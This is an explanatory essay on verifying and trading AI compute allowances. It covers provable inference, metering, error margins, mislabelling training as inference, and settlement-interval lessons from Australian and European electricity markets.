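Anthropic released a third tool, FlashProve, in November 2026. It produces a mathematical proof that a particular model generated a particular reply, without revealing the model's weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that a proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds to check. In tests with a 400-billion-parameter Meta model, each GPU did about 72 times less work when producing proofs than when only running the model, and 94 times less at the heaviest load.

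Proving a sample of replies would still be practical for a company. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add 7–9% to the compute used for the replies, and proving one in 10,000 would add less than 1%. Anthropic says such proofs could help verify limits on AI development, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026). But a proof that a model wrote one reply doesn't show what the company's other chips were doing, so it can't replace a count of total compute use.

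On-chip metering could keep code and conversations more private than a log would. The main security worry is that whoever controls the meter could also track the chip or switch it off. China rebuked Nvidia in 2025 after US lawmakers suggested building in such features. More generally, War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that any extra check that gives inspectors more certainty may also expose strategic information.

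According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, inspectors can verify the amount and allocation of compute now or in the near future. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, writes that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres. The two views may be compatible, because a government can force its own companies to open their records, whereas rival countries need tools that work without trust.

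### Why a small error can block a sale

Suppose each allowance covers one weighted GPU-hour. A firm holds 103 million allowances, reports that it used 100 million hours, and wants to sell the other 3 million. If the report could be wrong by up to 6% in either direction, the firm used between 94 million and 106 million hours, so it could have anything from 9 million spare allowances to a shortfall of 3 million.

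The surplus it can prove is

H − (1 + e) × R

where H is the number of allowances it holds, R is its reported use and e is the largest likely error. Here that is 103 − 106, or −3 million. The firm would need 109 million allowances to prove that it could spare 3 million.

Selling allowances can turn a reporting error into extra compute use. If the firm really used 106 million hours, it has already exceeded its allowances by 3 million. If it then sells 3 million allowances and the buyer uses them, the two firms together will be 6 million hours over.

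Random errors partly cancel out across the market. If ten firms each use 100 million hours and their reports are typically off by 6 million in either direction, the total is typically off by only about 19 million, or 1.9%. But firms save money by underreporting. At $2 per allowance, underreporting by 6% saves a firm of this size $12 million. If all ten underreport by 6%, the errors add up, and total use exceeds the reports by about 60 million hours.

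### Safety margins, discounts and later corrections

A regulator could require firms to surrender allowances for their reported use plus a safety margin. With a 6% margin, a firm that reports 100 million hours would have to surrender 106 million allowances. If it held 103 million, it would have to buy 3 million instead of selling 3 million. The regulator could set a smaller margin for firms that accept better audits. Cutting the margin from 20% to 6% would save the same firm 14 million allowances, worth $28 million at $2 each, which might persuade it to accept the audits.

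The regulator could instead discount sales, so that a buyer gets only 94 allowances for every 100 the seller gives up. This sounds like the right correction for a 6% error, but it usually isn't, because the error applies to all the compute the seller uses and the discount applies only to what it sells. The discount needed is

d = e × R / s

where s is the number of allowances the firm sells. For the firm that reports 100 million hours and wants to sell 3 million, d is 200%, which is impossible. If a firm holds 103 million allowances, reports only 50 million hours and sells 53 million, d is about 5.7%. Discounts therefore work for firms that sell most of their allowances, but not for firms that sell a small surplus.

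The third option is to let the firm sell now and correct its account after an audit. The table compares the options for the first firm, in millions, supposing for the last one that the audit finds the whole error:

| Rule | Result for the firm | Excess use if it really used 106 | Allowances wasted if it really used 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | sells 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 6% safety margin | buys 3 | 0 | 6 |
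| 6% discount on sales | sells 3, buyer gets 2.82 | 5.82 | 0.18 |
| Correction after audit | sells 3, may owe 6 later | 0 | 0 |

Correction looks best in the table, but it depends on the firm being able to pay. The firm earns $6 million by selling 3 million allowances at $2. If the audit finds that the firm used 106 million hours, and the price has risen to $4, the firm has to spend $24 million on the 6 million allowances it is missing. It may have gone bankrupt by then. The regulator could hold back part of the money from each sale until the audit is finished. The buyer's allowances should stay valid in any case, because the buyer had no way of knowing about the mistake.

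Corrections also can't fix errors that auditors don't find. Dean and Larsen expect the 6% error even with strong auditing, so a regulator that relied on corrections alone would still be exposed to it. It makes more sense to use corrections for mistakes in the fortnightly reports and a safety margin for errors the auditors are likely to miss.

How much error to accept is partly a political choice. War on the Rocks notes that in 1963, during talks on a nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the US wanted seven. Both numbers were judgements about how much doubt a government could accept. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

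### Why total use is easier to measure

The hours in a company's log have to add up to the hours its chips provide. For example, 100,000 H100s provide 33.6 million GPU-hours every two weeks. If the log lists 31.2 million hours of work and 2.4 million idle hours, it accounts for all of them. If the company leaves out a large job, the total falls short, or the company has to claim more idle time than its electricity bill supports. The auditor can check the number of chips against invoices from Nvidia.

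Those checks can't verify what the compute was used for. If a company labels 2 million hours of research as customer service, its total is still 33.6 million hours, and its chips and electricity bills are the same.

Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing reports compute and infrastructure costs of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion for serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went to training, research and internal use. But Anthropic treats its compute as one shared resource and doesn't explain how it decides the split. Outsiders also can't tell how much of the 66% was safety research. The total is in dollars, which a regulator couldn't convert into GPU-hours without knowing what Anthropic paid for each kind of chip.

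Errors about purpose also matter more when a category is small. If a company mislabels a share m of its total compute, and a category should contain a share c, the relative error in that category is

m / c

Suppose a company may use up to 15% of its compute for capabilities research and reports using 15%, but the true share is 21% because it mislabelled 6% of its compute. Its reported total compute is correct, but it has left out 29% of its capabilities research and exceeded the limit by 40%.

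### Schemes that cover only training or only inference

Christoph's permits cover large training runs, while Bornstein and Bedi's allowances cover only consumer inference. Both schemes therefore depend on measuring what compute is used for, even if auditors can measure total use well.

Training has become harder to distinguish from inference. When the EU drafted its AI Act, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, used 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also use a lot of compute to generate training data and to improve a model's reasoning after that first stage, and much of this work can look like inference to an outside observer.

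Suppose a developer uses 50 units of compute for the first stage of training, 30 to generate and grade practice answers, and 20 to serve customers. If inspectors count only the first stage as training, the developer needs 50 permits for work that took 80 units. Under an inference scheme, the developer might owe allowances for 20 units or for 50, depending on whether the regulator counts the practice answers as inference. If the two schemes used different definitions, the developer might owe for those 30 units twice or not at all.

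Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to make the definition easier to enforce. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than let risky work escape, and they don't worry much about activities that use very little compute. They say the simplest rule would be to count everything an AI company does, but they prefer some exemptions so that companies can use their remaining compute to improve safety and give outsiders access to their models. If auditors struggled with the exemptions, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping the ones for narrow safety research and product development.

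The AI Futures Project's earlier proposal avoids part of the problem by requiring publication. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and perhaps 25% for safety research. They would also have to publish the code and results of that research, with a few exceptions. An auditor would mainly check that the company had published the work. A company that counted capabilities research as safety research would pay for all of it and share the benefits with its competitors. But researchers might avoid using the company's best code in safety experiments for fear of giving it away, which would make the experiments less useful. The proposal suggests starting with a minimum of about 5% to test the rule.

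An allowance scheme could charge for a company's total compute, exempting only the part that the company can prove went to an exempt use. Suppose serving customers is exempt, and a company uses 100 units and says that 70 went to customers, but the auditor can confirm only 66. The company then owes allowances for 34 units instead of 30. Poor records would cost the company money instead of saving it money, so it would have a reason to keep good ones. It would also have a reason to charge customers for the extra allowances if they don't want it to store their conversations.

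## How often to trade: settlement intervals in electricity markets

A regulator that can measure compute still has to decide how often to measure it and how often firms should trade. Electricity markets have dealt with similar choices for decades, and the CFTC has cited electricity as a precedent for compute derivatives. An electricity market divides the day into settlement intervals, such as half-hours, and sets a price for each. The interval depends on the meters, because nobody can bill a customer for five minutes of use if the meter records only half-hours.

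Australia shortened its settlement interval from 30 minutes to 5 in October 2021. Europe's main day-ahead market went from an hour to 15 minutes in 2025.

### How averaging paid the wrong generators

Australia's market operator decides every five minutes which power stations should run, and sets a price each time. Until 2021, it paid them the average of six of those prices. Suppose the price jumps to A$6,000 per megawatt-hour (MWh) for five minutes and then falls to A$60 for the next 25. The average is

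(6,000 + 5 × 60) / 6 = A$1,050

A battery reacts immediately and delivers 10 MWh during the spike. A gas plant needs ten minutes to start, so it misses the spike and delivers 40 MWh afterwards. Its fuel costs A$100 per MWh, or A$4,000 in total.

| | Battery | Gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| Payment with 30-minute settlement | A$10,500 | A$42,000 |
| Payment with 5-minute settlement | A$60,000 | A$2,400 |

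With 30-minute settlement, the gas plant earns four times as much as the battery, although other plants could have supplied its electricity for A$60 per MWh. With 5-minute settlement, the gas plant would lose A$1,600 by running, so it stays off.

Generators that arrived late would even offer negative prices to make sure the operator chose them. If a spike of A$15,000 was followed by five prices at the legal minimum of −A$1,000, they all still received the average of A$1,667. AEMC's *Five Minute Settlement* (2017), in which Australia's rule-maker ordered the change, calls this "piling in".

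Customers had the opposite problem. A factory might use 50 MWh in the first 25 minutes at A$60, expecting to pay A$3,000. If the price then hit A$15,000 in the last five minutes, the average rose to A$2,550 and the factory owed A$127,500 for electricity it had already used. Sun Metals, which runs a zinc refinery, asked for the change in 2015.

Generators sometimes caused the spikes themselves. A generator that had sold a lot of power early in the half-hour could withdraw capacity near the end, which raised the average price for everything it had sold. A 2016 rule discouraged these late changes, but spikes in the first five minutes then became the larger problem. In 2016–17, the typical gap between the 5-minute and 30-minute prices was about 40% of the average price in Queensland and South Australia.

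### Meters, software and cost

Australia had chosen half-hour settlement because the best billing meters of the 1990s recorded at that interval, according to the Australian Energy Council's *Five-minute settlement starts* (2021). As a cheap fix, Sun Metals proposed estimating five-minute use from the systems that control power stations and other large equipment. The AEMC thought those readings weren't accurate enough and insisted on billing meters, which made the project far more expensive.

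Companies reprogrammed most of the meters instead of replacing them. A meter that has to store 35 days of readings now needs room for 10,080 readings, up from 1,680. For many smaller customers, the operator still estimates how electricity use was spread over each half-hour. Generators also had to change their bidding software to handle 288 intervals a day instead of 48.

The work took almost four years. The market operator spent A$121 million, and the Australian Energy Council estimated that generators and retailers would spend another A$200–300 million, with similar costs for networks and metering companies. WattClarity's *(belatedly) one year on from Five Minute Settlement* puts the total at A$500 million to A$1 billion and criticises the lack of an official total.

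AEMC calculated that a price cut of only A$0.50 per MWh would save nearly A$100 million a year, enough to pay for the change in five to ten years. But it did not model whether prices would fall, because it thought the results would depend on too many assumptions.

### What happened to prices and batteries

Mwampashi, Sklibosios Nikitopoulos and Rai (2022), in *From 30- to 5-Minute Settlement Rule in the NEM*, studied the first eight months of five-minute settlement. They found that the change raised average wholesale prices in Queensland, New South Wales and Tasmania but had no significant effect on them in the other two states. It had no measurable effect on how much prices fluctuated. *First look at the new settlement rule of Australia’s electricity market* (2023), a UTS article by two of the researchers, suggests that prices rose because generators no longer had a reason to rush to offer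 power at very low prices after a spike.

Another early study, *How do changes in settlement periods affect wholesale market prices?*, estimated that prices in the first three months were about 4.9% lower than they would otherwise have been, according to the Electricity Authority's *Could Kiwi consumers benefit from 5-minute settlement?*. An energy crisis in 2022 also makes the effect on prices hard to isolate.

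The evidence on behaviour is clearer. WattClarity found much less piling in after the change, though the practice had only ever affected a small share of intervals. A consultancy quoted in Energy-Storage.news' *Battery storage assets in Europe could see 3% ROI uplift* reports that batteries' yearly income from buying cheap power and selling it at higher prices has risen 20% in New South Wales since the change. Black coal plants also earned more, which Mwampashi and colleagues hadn't expected. Three companies supply about 80% of the electricity, and a shorter interval doesn't make them compete harder.

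New Zealand's regulator, the Electricity Authority, decided in 2026 not to follow Australia for now. It estimated that the change would cost around NZ$100 million and saw no clear benefit to consumers, because the country's hydroelectric plants already handle short swings well. Large industrial customers had also said that safety and production limits made it hard to change their electricity use every five minutes.

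### Europe's quarter-hours

Every day at noon, an auction sets the next day's electricity prices across most of Europe. Since 1 October 2025 it has set 96 prices, one for each quarter-hour, instead of 24. According to SDAC (2025), the partnership that runs the auction, EU rules already required grid operators to use quarter-hours when charging firms for differences between their planned and actual use or output. Shorter intervals also suit wind and solar power, whose output can change a lot within an hour. The exchanges had to upgrade the program that matches bids across borders, and the start slipped from June to the end of September.

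Hourly trading had also been disturbing the grid's frequency, which rises above its normal 50 hertz when there is too much power and falls below it when there is too little. Suppose demand rises steadily from 40 to 44 gigawatts over an hour. Power stations that have sold a constant 42 gigawatts produce 2 gigawatts too much at the start and 2 too little at the end. If they sell 40.5, 41.5, 42.5 and 43.5 gigawatts in successive quarter-hours, the gap between supply and demand is never more than 0.5.

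*Impact of Market Reforms on Deterministic Frequency Deviations* (Böttcher, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) compares the last three months of 2025 with the same months of 2024. The time the grid frequency spent at least 0.075 hertz away from normal fell from 5.7 hours to 2.3. It had been almost 8 hours in the summer just before the reform, so a gradual improvement probably doesn't explain the drop. The figures vary a lot from year to year, though, and the comparison covers only three months after the reform.

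Some of the old pattern remains. Operators of conventional power stations don't want to start them up for only 15 minutes, so they often offer several quarter-hours as a block, and many blocks still begin and end on the hour. The disturbances that occur every 15 minutes have also grown.

### Three clocks

In an allowance scheme, trading allowances, measuring use and surrendering allowances can each happen at different intervals. In the EU carbon market, firms trade all day but report their emissions and surrender allowances once a year. Electricity markets have to measure use at least as often as the price changes, but an allowance scheme doesn't, because an allowance that is valid all year can cover an hour of use in either March or November.

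Electricity markets also set payment dates separately from the settlement interval. Australia moved to earlier payment in August 2026 without changing its five-minute interval. Firms now settle their bills nine business days after each billing period, according to AEMO's *Reallocation Timetable*. AEMC's *Shortening the settlement cycle* (2024) cites an estimate that paying sooner would reduce the security that firms must provide by A$140–280 million, because they would owe less at any one time.

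Surrendering allowances more often would reduce a compute regulator's risk in the same way. Suppose a firm uses 100 million GPU-hours a year, each needing an allowance worth $2, and surrenders allowances nine months after the year ends. Just before the deadline it could owe allowances for 21 months of use, worth $350 million. If it surrendered them one month after each quarter, it would never owe more than four months' worth, or about $67 million. Auditors would have less time to check each report, but the regulator could correct the quarterly figures after a full year-end audit.

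### Continuous trading and periodic auctions

European electricity markets use both periodic auctions and continuous trading. In a periodic auction, the exchange collects orders for a while and then trades them all at one price. In continuous trading, it matches each order as soon as it finds a suitable one on the other side. Continuous trading for the next day opens at 15:00, after the noon auction, so that firms can adjust as their forecasts change, according to *Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets* (2026).

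The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argued in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) that continuous trading rewards speed too much. Suppose someone is offering shares at $10.00 when news comes out that makes them worth $10.50. The fastest trader buys at $10.00 before the seller can cancel. Traders therefore spend heavily to be a fraction of a second faster, and sellers charge everyone a bit more to cover their losses to faster traders.

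Budish, Cramton and Shim studied two investments that track the same American share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When one price moved before the other, traders could profit from the gap. As trading got faster, the typical gap shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011. Traders had to act sooner to profit from a gap, but the profit from each one hardly changed.

They proposed holding an auction about every tenth of a second. A trader who is one millisecond faster then has an advantage only if the news arrives in the last millisecond before an auction, which happens about 1% of the time. If several traders see the news in time, they have to outbid one another, which pushes the price towards $10.50 and gives the seller most of the gain.

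### Fewer traders, fewer auctions

A tenth of a second between auctions is long enough to end a race between computers, but it wouldn't help a market that gets only a few orders a day. Suppose four buyers and four sellers of compute allowances arrive at random in an average five-day week. The chance that at least one of each arrives is 30% on a given day and 96% over a whole week. Unfilled orders can wait until the next day, but a daily auction would still often have one buyer facing one seller, and the price would depend on who bargains harder.

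Frequent auctions may also make it easier for a few firms to keep prices high without communicating. AEMC warns that bidders learn each other's strategies when they repeat an auction many times, especially if they are selling identical products. Compute allowances would be identical, and the same handful of companies would bid every time.

Monthly auctions would bring more orders into each auction, but a firm that ran short the day after one was held would have to wait weeks for the next. Firms could trade privately between auctions, though if most did, few orders would be left for the auction itself. Holding auctions less often also wouldn't stop a very large firm from moving the price.

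### Choosing intervals for compute

Nobody has tested these intervals on compute, so the suggestions here are inferences from electricity and carbon markets.

If the cap is on total use over a year, firms can trade infrequently. Even if a firm's use grows 2.5-fold a year, it rises by only about 8% a month, so the firm could manage with monthly auctions. It should still buy allowances as it goes, so that a jump in the price just before the deadline doesn't make a whole year's use more expensive.

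A limit on how many chips a firm runs at once needs much more frequent measurement. Suppose the limit is 1,000 chips, and a firm runs 500 for twelve hours and 1,500 for the next twelve. Hourly records would show the breach, but a daily total would hide it because the average is 1,000. A regulator worried about training probably wouldn't need five-minute records, because large training runs take weeks, whereas a power grid can fail within minutes if supply and demand don't match.

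Firms could trade these limits too, but each allowance would have to specify the hours it covered, as electricity contracts do. If a firm sold the right to run 500 chips from 18:00 to midnight, it would have to stop running 500 of its chips at 18:00, just as the buyer started running 500 more. One auction a day could cover all 24 hours of the next day, as Europe's noon electricity auction does, so that the few traders would all bid at the same time.

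Whatever the limit, companies should record when each job starts and ends from the beginning of the scheme. The regulator could then add up the same records by the hour, day or year, and shorten the interval without replacing the logs. To shorten its interval, Australia spent years changing electricity meters and software that worked in half-hours.

A developer needs to secure allowances for a long training run in advance. Suppose it plans to use 90 million GPU-hours over 90 days, which takes about 41,700 chips. If it buys a third of the allowances each month and the price jumps from $2 to $5 per GPU-hour before the last purchase, it pays $270 million instead of $180 million. If nobody will sell, it has to stop the run. It can save the partly trained model and continue later, but if it rents the chips at $3 an hour each, leaving them idle costs $3 million a day.

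The developer could avoid this risk by buying all the allowances before the run starts. At an interest rate of 10%, that would cost only about $2 million more than paying day by day. The regulator could also require the developer to deposit the allowances in advance, so that it couldn't finish training and then go bankrupt without surrendering any. If the run failed after a month, the developer would get two thirds of its allowances back and could sell them. A run that went over its planned length would still need more allowances, perhaps weeks before the next auction, so the regulator might keep a small reserve to sell at a high fixed price.
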